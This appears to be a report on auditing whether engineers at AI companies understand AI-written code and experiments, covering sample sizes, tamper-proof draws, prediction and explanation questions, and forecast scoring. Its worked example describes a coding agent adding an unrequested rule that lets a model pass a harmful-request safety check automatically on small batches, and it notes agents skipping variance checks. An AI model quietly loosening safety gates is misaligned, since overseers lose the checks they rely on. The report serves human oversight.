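
Bodkin and colleagues make the team answerable, because they argue that research is too collaborative for one engineer to answer for all of it. For every important question, at least one of the people responsible must be able to give an adequate answer, but it can be a different person each time. The company proposes who attends. The auditors check the names against the project's history, and can summon others who played a material part and disregard anyone who had no role.

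Whether the assessor questions one engineer or the whole team can change the result more than any other choice. Suppose three people worked on a change, each has a 70% chance of being able to answer any given question, and the assessor asks five questions that all need a good answer. One engineer alone passes with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The team can answer any one question with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and all five with probability 0.973⁵, or about 87%. This assumes that the three people's gaps are independent. The team would gain less from answering together if they had all relied on the same AI-written summary, because they would tend to miss the same things, and more if they were specialists who had divided the work between them.

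When a team answers together, the failure rate is the share of changes that the responsible staff cannot explain even with each other's help. This is the natural measure of how well an organisation understands its work, but it can hide dependence on one expert. Assessors can reduce this risk by noting which questions only one person could answer. If the named engineer has to answer alone, the rate instead measures the share of changes that this engineer cannot explain unaided. That matters where one person has to act without help, for instance to decide at night whether to stop a training run. The minimum level of understanding that Lin and colleagues propose is also a standard for individuals.

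### Changes whose author has left

Sometimes the only person who understood a change has left the company. Under the rules Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors confirm from the records that this person was responsible for it. Colleagues who continue to build on the work then have a fixed period to show that they understand it, with a suggested limit of two months for important systems. During that period, a gap caused by the departure results in a conditional pass, which requires a current team member to learn what is missing.

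This is a sensible rule for a gate, since a resignation should not halt a project overnight, but an indicator needs a rule for counting such cases. Suppose that, of 40 changes drawn, current staff fail to explain 6 of their own, and nobody can explain another 4 because their authors have left. Counting those 4 as passes gives a failure rate of 15%, but generously assumes that the authors understood their work. Dropping them gives 17%, the rate for changes whose authors are still there. Counting them as failures gives 25%, the share that the organisation cannot explain today. The 25% is the most useful figure if the code is still running, but the organisation should report the 4 cases separately, because fixing them requires better handovers rather than closer attention to AI output.

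## Choosing how many changes to sample and drawing them

The number of changes an organisation needs to draw from its sampling frame depends on what it wants to find out. If engineers would fail the audit on a tenth of all changes, about 20 audits will usually turn up at least one failure. A rough estimate of the failure rate takes about 60 audits, and reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 in each quarter.

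### Finding at least one failure

Suppose staff would fail on 10% of the changes in the frame. A change drawn at random then has a 90% chance of passing, two changes both pass with probability 0.9², and n changes all pass with probability 0.9ⁿ. For any failure rate f, the probability P of finding at least one failure in n audits is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Taking natural logarithms of 1 − P = (1 − f)ⁿ and rearranging gives the number of audits needed:

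n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For a 90% chance of finding a failure at a 10% failure rate, this is −2.303 / −0.105, or 21.9, so the organisation needs 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures for other cases:

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Food inspectors use the same formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, also gives 22 samples for a 10% violation rate. For a 1% rate it gives 230, so random audits are a poor way to find rare failures.

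The formula assumes that assessors recognise every gap in understanding. If they catch only 70% of the gaps, only 7% of audits will fail when the true failure rate is 10%. Replacing 0.10 with 0.07 in the formula raises the number of audits from 22 to 32. An organisation that still did 22 would have an 80% chance of finding a failure instead of 90%.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget, since this gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%. They would treat a failure as a reason for closer scrutiny. However, an organisation with a failure rate of only 5% would still have a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely at that change and the team behind it, but weak evidence that failures are common.

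Even if all 22 audited changes pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%, or one change in eight, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is the failure rate f at which 22 passes in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)²² = 0.05 gives f = 12.7%.

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check whether staff have followed a procedure, such as approving invoices before payment. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US regulator of company auditors, gives the example of 60 items without a single deviation from the procedure. The auditor may then conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which federal auditors in the United States use, has a table for samples that contain some deviations, at 90% confidence:

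| Items tested | Deviations allowed if the limit is 5% | Deviations allowed if the limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |

GAO warns auditors not to enlarge a sample that has produced too many deviations and then judge the larger sample by the same table, because this gives the organisation a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is exactly 5%, an auditor who tests 45 items has about a 10% chance of seeing no deviations and wrongly accepting the procedure. If the auditor can extend the sample to 78 items after finding one deviation, that risk rises to about 14%. A company that audits understanding should likewise fix the number of audits in advance, so that it cannot keep adding audits until the result improves.

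These precedents support the arithmetic, but they don't show that small samples are enough for auditing understanding. GAO accepts 90% confidence partly because auditors have other evidence about the same procedures, including observation and tests of the accounts. An AI company has little other evidence about what its staff understand, which argues for a higher confidence level or a larger sample.

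### Estimating the failure rate

An organisation that uses the audit as an indicator wants to know the failure rate itself. To estimate a rate f within a margin of e either way, at 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / e²

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95% of a bell curve. At a failure rate of 20%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 62 audits, and a margin of 5 points takes 246. Halving the margin always requires about four times as many audits.

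The formula requires a guess at the rate the audit is meant to measure. An organisation without a good guess can assume a rate of 50%, which requires the largest sample, 97 audits for a margin of 10 points. The approximation is poor for small samples and rates near zero, which need other methods, but it is good enough to show how imprecise a typical result would be. With 10 failures in 40 audits, the estimated rate is 25%, with a margin of about 13 points either way.

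The number of changes in the frame has little effect on the sample size. For a frame of N changes, the finite-population correction reduces a sample of n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). With 4,000 changes, it reduces 62 audits to 61 and 246 to 232. With 400 changes, it reduces them to 54 and 153. GAO considers the effect small unless the sample exceeds a tenth of the population. The federal rules for gasoline manufacturers in the eCFR (the online edition of US regulations) apply the correction through a table. Auditors check 29 results from any population of 66 or more, 25 from one of 41 to 65, and 20 from one of 26 to 40. A small AI company therefore cannot do many fewer audits than a large one, although each audit takes a larger share of its staff's time.

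### Noticing a rise between quarters

Managers may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is getting worse. This takes the largest samples, because chance affects both quarters' results. Suppose an organisation wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise from f₁ to f₂, and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a change when nothing has changed. The number of audits it needs in each quarter is about

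n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 audits in each quarter. With 40 audits a quarter, the organisation would notice that rise only about one time in four.

Testing only for a rise reduces the requirement to about 155. The organisation could also do 50 audits a quarter and compare whole years, but it would then need two years of data, during which it might replace its AI tools several times.

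Larger rises are much easier to detect, and about 30 audits a quarter are enough to detect a jump from 10% to 40%. A modest programme would therefore probably detect a sudden, severe loss of understanding, but a slow decline of two or three points a quarter could go on for a year or more before the audits produced convincing evidence of it.

### Sorting instead of estimating

A company that cannot sample enough changes to estimate the failure rate precisely can instead decide only whether the rate is acceptable. Factories developed lot quality assurance sampling for this purpose. An inspector tests a few items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if the number of defects reaches a set limit. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* explains that surveys using this method typically need smaller samples than those that estimate a rate.

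Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, designed a check on the records of community health workers in Rwanda. They wanted to distinguish areas where at most 5% of records were wrong from areas where at least 25% were, with no more than a 10% risk of misclassifying either kind. A sample of 20 households is enough if the checker classes an area as poor when 3 or more records are wrong.

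The samples can be small because the gap between 5% and 25% is wide. For areas with true rates in between, the classification depends heavily on luck. The rule classes an area as poor about 32% of the time at a true rate of 10%, and about 60% of the time at 15%. A narrower gap requires a much larger sample. In *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, researchers needed 76 records from each clinic to separate clinics with 5% of records wrong from those with 15%. A clinic with seven or more discrepancies was marked for an exhaustive review.

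An AI company could use the rule of 20 audits and 3 failures in the same way, to decide whether to investigate its engineers' understanding more fully. *Guidelines for Field Surveys of the Quality of Medicines* recommends a similar sequence, with lot sampling as possibly the cheapest first step before a full survey. The company would first have to choose an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate, and nobody yet has good grounds for setting them at 5% and 25%. Applying the rule to every team would also be expensive, because each team would need its own 20 audits.

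### Ways of drawing the sample

Most of these calculations assume a simple random draw, in which every change has the same chance of selection. The organisation freezes its list of changes, numbers them, and has a computer pick numbers at random. The PCAOB requires that every item can be selected, and says that the method should ideally cover the whole period under audit. If assessors drew only from the last two weeks of a quarter, teams could learn which weeks would be checked. Drawing a few changes every week avoids this and lets assessors question staff while their memory of the work is fresh, but the number drawn should be proportional to the number of changes made that week. Otherwise, changes made in quiet weeks will be more likely to be selected.

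An outsider should be able to check the draw afterwards. In July 2022, a media outlet reported that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might not have chosen taxpayers at random for audits that were meant to be random. The head of the IRS and members of Congress asked for a review, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published its findings in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). An AI company can make such a dispute easier to settle by keeping the frozen list, the selection program and the program's starting number, or seed. Anyone with access to all three can repeat the draw and get the same changes. The company and the assessors should each contribute part of the seed after freezing the list, so that neither side can try several seeds and keep the most convenient result.

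A stratified draw divides the frame into groups and samples each separately. If 400 of 4,000 changes could do serious damage, a simple random sample of 60 would contain 6 of them on average, and about one sample in seven would contain 3 or fewer. Drawing 30 of these high-consequence changes and 30 routine ones guarantees enough of the former to examine them as a group. The estimate of the overall failure rate would be less precise, because routine changes make up nine-tenths of the frame but only half of the sample. If both groups had a failure rate of 20%, the margin of error for the whole frame would be about 13 points, compared with 10 for a simple random sample of the same size.

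In a risk-weighted draw, any change can be picked, but suspicious ones are more likely to be. Bodkin and colleagues propose warning signs that could set the weights, such as how long people spent inspecting an agent's output, how concrete their instructions were, and how much they commented in code review. Suppose a fifth of changes carry a warning sign and have a 30% failure rate, while the rest have a 5% rate, so the overall rate is 10%. If each suspicious change is four times as likely to be picked as any other, half of the draws will be suspicious changes, and 12 audits will give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. An unweighted draw would need 22 audits for the same chance.

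Assessors can still calculate an unbiased failure rate from this draw because they know every change's chance of selection. They give each suspicious change a quarter of the weight of any other change. But Bodkin and colleagues have not tested whether their warning signs predict poor understanding. If they don't, the unequal weights make the estimate less precise with no benefit. A company would do better to start with a stratified draw and use its results to learn which warning signs work.

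Some changes, such as the code that starts a company's largest training run, are too important to leave to a random draw. The PCAOB has auditors examine such items individually and exclude them from the group they sample. An AI company can do the same, provided it removes these changes from the sampling frame before the draw and adds their results to the sample estimate as an exact count.

### Several changes from the same engineer

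Preparing an audit takes a long time, so assessors may want to question an engineer about several changes once they have studied the system involved. They could draw engineers at random, then draw a few changes by each. Each audit then takes less time to prepare but is less informative, because an engineer who understands one change is more likely to understand the next.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for the same engineer are. It is 0 if one result gives no clue to the others, and 1 if every engineer either passes or fails on everything. When assessors draw m changes from each engineer, the uncertainty of the estimate (its variance) increases by a factor known as the design effect:

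design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 3 changes from each of 20 engineers and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. The 60 audits give about the same precision as 38 audits that each cover a different engineer. To match the precision of 60 such audits, the assessors would need 96.

Whether sampling several changes per engineer saves time depends on ρ. Suppose an engineer's first change takes assessors 45 hours and each further one takes 25. Sixty changes by different engineers would then take 2,700 hours. For the same precision, sampling three changes per engineer would take about 2,300 hours if ρ is 0.1 and about 3,000 if it is 0.3. The two designs take equal time when ρ is near 0.2. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for understanding of code, but a first round of audits could provide a rough estimate.

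Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues show that a sample must be much larger when it is concentrated on a few people. At a correlation of 0.1, their check needs 20 households if each belongs to a different health worker, 45 if it covers only 3 workers, and 136 if it covers only 2. But the three-worker sample was the cheapest in one of their scenarios, at $1,950 compared with $10,200 for 20 workers, because reaching another worker cost 50 times as much as checking another household.

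A simple random draw from the full list of changes does not have this problem, even if it includes three changes by one engineer, so the ordinary margin of error still holds for that quarter's list. The correlation matters again when a company compares quarters to judge whether its working habits have changed, since a few prolific engineers could account for much of the difference.

Bodkin and colleagues expect outright failures to be rare in a pilot and would also count weaknesses in individual topics, such as design or the analysis of results. They grade five topics, so 22 audits produce 110 grades. But the five grades in an audit concern the same people and work, so they are likely to be correlated. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and 110 grades carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. That is still more than 22, and weaknesses should be more common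 than failures.

### Protecting the draw

Under the rules Bodkin and colleagues propose, assessors may study a change and then skip the meeting if the records show that people understood it or the risk is low. They must not do this with randomly drawn changes, because it can bias the failure rate. Suppose staff would fail on 8 of 40 drawn changes, or 20%. If the assessors set aside 15 that look well understood, one of which would have failed, they find 7 failures in the remaining 25 and report 28%. If they instead set aside changes that looked unimportant, and staff had paid little attention to those, the reported rate would be too low. Counting the 15 as passes does not solve the problem, because nobody has tested whether staff understood them.

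Missed meetings can bias the result in the same way, since a team that cannot explain its work has a reason to be unavailable. GAO and PCAOB tell financial auditors that they should ordinarily treat an item they cannot test as a deviation. If 3 of 30 meetings do not happen and staff fail in 3 of the other 27, the failure rate is 11% without the missed meetings and 20% if they count as failures. The organisation should report both figures and use the higher one when the team had no good reason for its absence. It may replace a drawn change only if that change did not belong in the frame, for example because it was a duplicate entry. GAO makes a similar exception for properly cancelled cheques.

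Assessors will also want to follow up suspicions, and they should report these cases separately because a combined failure rate depends on the mix of random and hand-picked changes. Suppose staff fail on 2 of 22 random changes and 9 of 18 hand-picked ones, a combined rate of 28%. Next quarter the assessors have fewer suspicions, and staff fail on 3 of 32 random changes and 4 of 8 hand-picked ones. The combined rate falls to 18%, although the random rate is still 9% and the hand-picked rate is still 50%.

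The IRS keeps its two kinds of audit separate for this reason. GAO reports that the IRS examines a random sample of tax returns, using different procedures from those of its routine audits, and uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS stratifies this sample by characteristics such as whether a taxpayer is self-employed, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). If the IRS chooses taxpayers for routine audits because it expects to find errors, those audits can't support such an estimate. Examiners miss some errors even in the random audits, and adjusting for this nearly doubles part of the estimate.

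### What the audits cost

The only published cost estimate comes from the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose. They expect 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of assessors' time, or some 45 hours each, and about 150 hours of staff time. Two assessors would work full-time and complete about two audits a week. A meeting of 90 minutes takes up only 3 of the 45 hours, so nearly all of the cost lies in choosing and studying the work and writing the report. Nobody has run the pilot, and the true figure could be quite different. At 45 hours per audit, the samples would cost:

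| Aim | Audits | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of finding a failure at a 10% rate | 22 | 1,000 |
| The same, if assessors catch 70% of gaps | 32 | 1,400 |
| Estimate a 20% rate within 10 points | 62 | 2,800 |
| Estimate a 20% rate within 5 points | 246 | 11,000 |
| Notice a rise from 10% to 20% | 200 per quarter | 9,000 per quarter |

A leading AI company could easily pay for 9,000 hours a quarter, but it might not find the 18 full-time assessors needed to do the work. Each assessor needs expert knowledge of AI research and access to the company's most sensitive systems. A quarterly sample of about 60 changes is more realistic and needs five or six assessors.

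Shorter audits would allow a larger sample. The estimate of 45 hours is for whole contributions, and a single pull request should take less. If a routine change took 10 hours, the time for 30 long audits would cover 135 short ones. However, an assessor who spends less time studying a change will probably overlook more gaps. A larger sample reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct a failure rate that is too low because assessors miss failures. A company should therefore shorten its audits only after checking that the short version finds most of what the long one finds.

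### A running example

A fictional AI developer merges 4,000 AI-made changes in a quarter, each as one pull request. It can list these changes reliably because its tools record AI authorship with each commit. A written rule sorts them by the part of the system they affect. The 400 high-consequence changes affect the code that trains models, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, or the controls on what agents may do. The other 3,600 are routine.

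The company freezes each week's list of changes and draws at random from both groups in proportion to that week's volume, reaching 30 changes per group by the end of the quarter. If 10% of a group's changes would fail, 30 audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, provided assessors recognise every gap. If all 30 pass, the group's failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. At a failure rate of 20%, the margin of error for each group is about 14 percentage points either way.

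The 60 audits take about 2,700 hours of assessors' time and 400 hours of staff time. They cover 7.5% of the high-consequence changes and less than 1% of the routine ones. Each high-consequence change in the sample represents about 13 changes on the list, and each routine one represents 120, so the company must weight the two results accordingly when it calculates an overall failure rate.

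## Asking for predictions and explanations

Suppose one of the 30 high-consequence changes in the fictional developer's sample adds a safety check. Before each release, a program sends the new model 1,000 harmful requests and labels each reply "refused" or "complied", or "error" if the reply takes too long. An engineer asked a coding agent for a function that passes the model if it refuses at least 95% of the requests. The agent wrote this one in Python:

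```python
def passes_check(labels):
    scored = [x for x in labels if x != "error"]
    if len(scored) < 50:
        return True
    refused = scored.count("refused")
    return refused / len(scored) >= 0.95
```

The function first drops the errors. If fewer than 50 replies remain, the model passes automatically. Otherwise it passes if at least 95% of the remaining replies are refusals. The agent added the 50-reply rule, which the engineer had not asked for, so that colleagues could try out the release program with a handful of requests.

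### Questions about a piece of code

For this function, an assessor could ask these prediction questions:

| Kind of question | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| An edge case | The server fails and only 40 requests get a reply. The model complied with all 40. Does it pass? | Yes, because 40 is below 50. |
| Removing a line | What changes if someone deletes the rule about 50 replies? | The model above would fail. If no request got a reply, the function would divide by zero and crash. |
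| A broken test | Three tests use 1,000 replies with 970 refusals, 1,000 with 900, and 10 with 10. Which one breaks if small batches fail instead of passing? | Only the last, which expects a pass. |

An engineer who knows only about the 95% threshold will probably say that the model in the first case fails. This mistake is serious because a server fault could lead the company to release a model that had complied with every harmful request it answered. A program has far more edge cases than anyone can ask about, so assessors should choose those where a wrong belief would do damage. They should also run the code on each case before the meeting to establish the correct answer.

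In a real change, these six lines would be among hundreds of others. The engineer should answer from memory first, then open the file and check. Someone who gets the answer wrong but finds the rule within a minute understands the change better than someone who cannot find it at all. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want assessors to consider how much effort an answer took, given how hard the question was.

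Explanation questions cover what a prediction can't reach:

- **Purpose:** Why does a small batch pass automatically?
- **Rejected alternatives:** Why drop the replies that took too long, instead of counting them as failures to refuse?
- **Dependencies:** Which changes elsewhere in the system would alter this function's result?
- **Failure modes:** How could an unsafe model pass with a full batch of requests?

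The last question is the hardest. Harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, so a time limit removes mostly harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses 900 requests and complies with 100, but 60 of the harmful answers exceed the time limit. The function then calculates a refusal rate of 900/940, or 95.7%, and passes a model that refused only 90% of the requests. An engineer could answer all three prediction questions correctly without having thought of this problem.

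Questions about rejected alternatives need care with AI-made changes, because perhaps nobody considered any. "The agent chose that" is a sound answer only if the engineer can also say why they kept it, for example "because server faults would otherwise block good models." Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to be able to say what they specified and what the agent delivered, and it is useful to ask about both early in the meeting.

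### What teachers of programming have learned

Teachers have a similar problem with students who hand in working programs they do not understand. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) proposed software that questions students about their own code once it has passed its tests. It analyses and runs the program, records what happens, and fills in templates to produce questions such as "how many times does the loop on line 12 run?" or "describe the purpose of the condition on line 7".

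Their templates follow an existing model that divides knowledge of a program into its text, its execution and its purpose, at scales from a single element to the whole program. An assessor can use the model as a checklist. Questions about the text, such as which variable names occur in a function, are of little use in an audit because anyone can look up the answer. Answering a question about execution requires a prediction, and answering one about purpose requires an explanation. Assessors should ask both of these kinds of question about single lines and about how the parts of a change work together.

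Some evidence suggests that such questions measure understanding. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites research in which novices wrote working programs but failed simple questions about them. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023), success on two types of question predicted higher course marks. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) cites a similar link between performance on such questions and students' success and retention. But good students probably do better at everything, and course marks are very different from a professional's ability to notice that a safety check is passing the wrong models.

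Generating questions automatically could save assessors time, especially on small changes. However, software that can generate a question from the code can often answer it too. An engineer with an AI tool could read out a correct answer within seconds, so these questions are only useful if the engineer answers them without AI.

### Why an explanation needs a prediction to check it

Engineers who cannot explain a change may sincerely believe that they understand it. People overrate how well they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) writes that the original study asked students about devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and that people overrate their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts or procedures.

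Spinellis suggests that the same could well happen with algorithms and software designs. This inference from household devices has not been tested directly on code, but it fits the generous self-ratings in the planted-error experiment. Assessors should therefore ask the engineer to describe each step between a slow reply and the decision to release, rather than ask "do you understand how the check handles slow replies?"

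A fluent description can still mislead the assessor. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use a stricter criterion, simulatability, under which an explanation is good if it helps a person predict the system's output. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two refinements in *Predictive Credit*. Hase and colleagues (2020) accounted for explanations that give away the answer, and Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested predictions on related inputs.

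Assessors should pick cases that neither the documentation nor the tests cover, then change one detail. If the documentation states that batches of fewer than 50 replies pass, a question about 40 replies may only test whether the engineer has read it. An engineer who has memorised the first answer will struggle when the detail changes. For example, after the engineer explains why the model with 40 harmful replies passes, the assessor can ask what happens with 60. The model now fails, because 60 replies are enough for the function to apply the threshold.

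Ning and colleagues' own experiments give another reason to test explanations. They asked AI systems to forecast the results of planned experiments, with and without an AI-written explanation of why the planned change should work. In 72 experiments on models that predict how chemicals behave in laboratory tests, explanations reduced the disagreement between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, but the average error only fell from 0.0206 to 0.0204. In a separate check, an explanation of a known mechanism written by the researchers did improve forecasts, so the method could detect a useful explanation. People may react differently from AI forecasters, but two assessors who agree after hearing a confident explanation could both be wrong about what the program does.

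### Planting an error

A third format is to plant an error in a copy of the change and ask the engineer to find it. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes finding and correcting defects as an established way to test how well people understand code. The result is easier to score than an answer to an explanation question, because the engineer either finds the error or does not.

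Oertel and colleagues used five types of error that still let the program run. They shifted a number by one, altered a condition, changed a calculation, swapped one named value for another, or changed which branch the program takes. In the safety check, an assessor could replace "refused" with "complied" in the fifth line, so that the function passes models that comply with harmful requests. But any competent programmer would notice this, even one who had never seen the function.

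A subtler error is to make the last line divide by the total number of labels instead of the number of scored replies. Slow replies would then count against the model, and a model that refused 940 requests and timed out on 60 would fail with 94%. All three tests in the table would still pass because none of them contains an error label. To notice the problem, the engineer must know that the function is supposed to ignore slow replies. The assessor needs a written record of that intent, or the engineer could fairly argue that the altered version is the better design.

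Assessors should sometimes hand over an unaltered copy, so that "I see nothing wrong" can be the right answer. They should also give credit for any real error the engineer finds. The format takes time to prepare and works best for code that staff may have to repair in a hurry. A quicker version, which Qiao and colleagues used with the sports application, describes a symptom and asks which function the engineer would inspect first.

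### Forecasting an experiment

Experiments need a different procedure, in which the assessor asks for a prediction before the result is known. Suppose a team trains two small models, one on the company's usual data and one on the same data with near-duplicate documents filtered out. The team will adopt the filter if it raises the score on a coding benchmark by at least 1 point. An assessor could ask an engineer how likely a gain of that size is. Asking after the result is known wouldn't test the engineer's understanding, because anybody can repeat the result and think of a reason for it. People also tend to misremember what they expected.

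The company therefore has to record the forecast before any results come in, so it must draw experiments from a list of launches on the day they start rather than wait for the team to enter a conclusion in the register. Drawing at launch also catches experiments that the team later abandons. However, the team learns early that an audit is coming and may study this experiment more closely than others. The company can avoid this by keeping the draw secret until the meeting and asking for a short forecast at every launch, which takes a few minutes per experiment.

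A form should ask for more than a probability. Ning and colleagues used a card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, something measurable along the way, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would prove the idea wrong, and what would happen otherwise. In one of their experiments, none of 60 ordinary AI-written proposals covered all six, compared with 59 of 60 when the card asked for them. People might include more of this information than AI systems do, but a company should not count on project plans to contain it.

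The team must also make the forecast itself. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents predicted a range for the score before each test. Depending on the set-up, the score fell within that range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most misses were below it. A researcher who copied the agent's forecast would repeat its optimism, and the auditors would learn nothing about the researcher.

### Scoring the forecasts

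The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the team gives an 80% chance that the filter gains at least 1 point. Its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if that happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

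Researchers get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A researcher who believes that the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 95% raises the expected score to 0.27, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

A score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Suppose 40% of the company's past experiments reached their targets. A forecaster who knows nothing else and always says 40% will score 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, on average. The Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses to evaluate AI forecasts, measures the improvement on this base rate:

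skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score)

A team that averages 0.17 has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.24, or 0.29. A skill of 0 means the team's knowledge of its experiments added nothing to the base rate, and a negative skill means the team did worse than if it had quoted the base rate.

One forecast is almost no evidence of skill, and even 20 are too few. Suppose the team in this example gives about a 67% chance for half of its experiments and 13% for the rest, and these probabilities are accurate. After 20 forecasts, the margin of error on its 0.07-point advantage over the base rate is about 0.10 either way. Reducing the margin to 0.07 takes nearly 40 forecasts. To get that many, a company would usually have to pool forecasts from several teams or a whole year.

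### How well experts forecast

Even good researchers often forecast badly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best specialist on each topic averaged 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on the same pairs, which inflates that figure. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results was right 64.4% of the time.

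With 45 pairs, the margin of error on the majority's figure is about 15 points, so the specialists may have done somewhat better than chance. They also spent only about nine minutes on each pair and were judging other people's ideas. Staff at an AI company know their own systems and past results, which should help, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

Experts can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 experts tried to predict the results of experiments comparing versions of web pages. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they were highly confident. Yet they agreed so often that their 15 opinions carried about as much information as two independent ones. Assessors should therefore not mark a forecast as poor just because it differs from the one they would have made.

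Experts may know which results are predictable. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists in the natural sciences got about 20% of questions right overall, but about 80% of those they considered feasible to predict and 5% of those they considered infeasible. That conflicts with the web-page result, where confidence didn't indicate accuracy. A company could ask staff to rate how predictable each result is when they make a forecast, and check after a year whether they were more accurate on the results they rated more predictable.

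Newer work on predicting machine-learning experiments has mostly tested AI models, whose forecasts could be compared with a team's. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on 269 ideas for improving or worsening a program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of ideas but accounted for only half of the variation in its size. Its accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. If a company gives such a model the same information as the team and both forecasts are badly wrong, the experiment was probably hard to predict. If only the team's forecast is badly wrong, the assessor has reason to ask the team why.

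Some results are unpredictable because chance affects them too much. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated the effect of chance by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. A forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have had an error of at least 0.21.

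Chance could matter even more in the experiment with near-duplicate documents. If the benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1 point across repeated runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A filter with no effect would then appear to gain at least 1 point about 24% of the time. A filter that truly adds 1 point would show a gain that large only half the time, so nobody could forecast that result better than a coin toss.

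One of the best questions to ask about an experiment is "How much does this score vary when you repeat the run?" In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any gain smaller than that. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure it. Researchers who hand experiments to an agent need to know whether the agent has skipped this step.

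A wrong prediction about the safety check reveals a gap in understanding, because the code determines the answer. A wrong forecast about an experiment usually doesn't, and should not be enough on its own for a change to fail the audit. Bodkin and colleagues similarly do not fail staff for errors of scientific judgement that the staff can recognise and discuss. The assessor learns more by asking, once the result is in, what the team now believes and why.

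### Notice, cramming and memory

Bodkin and colleagues propose that assessors prepare without telling the team which change they are studying. The team learns of the audit only when the assessors schedule the meeting. The meeting must take place too soon for staff to fill serious gaps in their understanding, but Bodkin and colleagues do not specify how many days' notice to give.

The right notice period depends on the size of the change. An engineer could learn the safety check in ten minutes, so even an hour's notice allows cramming. Two working days would probably not be enough to learn a contribution with hundreds of commits from scratch.

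Cramming improves understanding, but only of the changes in the sample. Suppose staff at the fictional company approved 4,000 changes and did not understand 800 of them (20%) at the time. The sample of 60 would contain about 12 of these. If staff cram successfully for 6, the audit's failure rate will be 10% instead of 20%, and nearly all of the 800 will remain as poorly understood as before.

Short notice can also be unfair to staff who understood a change but have since forgotten the details. An engineer who knew about the rule for small batches in June may not recall it in August. Longer notice would let honest staff refresh their memory, but would also give others time to learn the change for the first time. Shortening the delay between approval and the meeting is better. With weekly draws, assessors could aim to meet the team within two or three weeks of the merge and give two working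 days' notice. Staff could also have half an hour before the meeting to reread the code and their own notes without AI. That would weaken the test for small changes, so staff should first answer questions about those from memory.

A pilot could test how much notice matters by randomly assigning half of the teams one day's notice and the other half five. With 30 audits in each group, it would detect only a large difference in failure rates. It also wouldn't show how much of the difference came from cramming and how much from honest revision.

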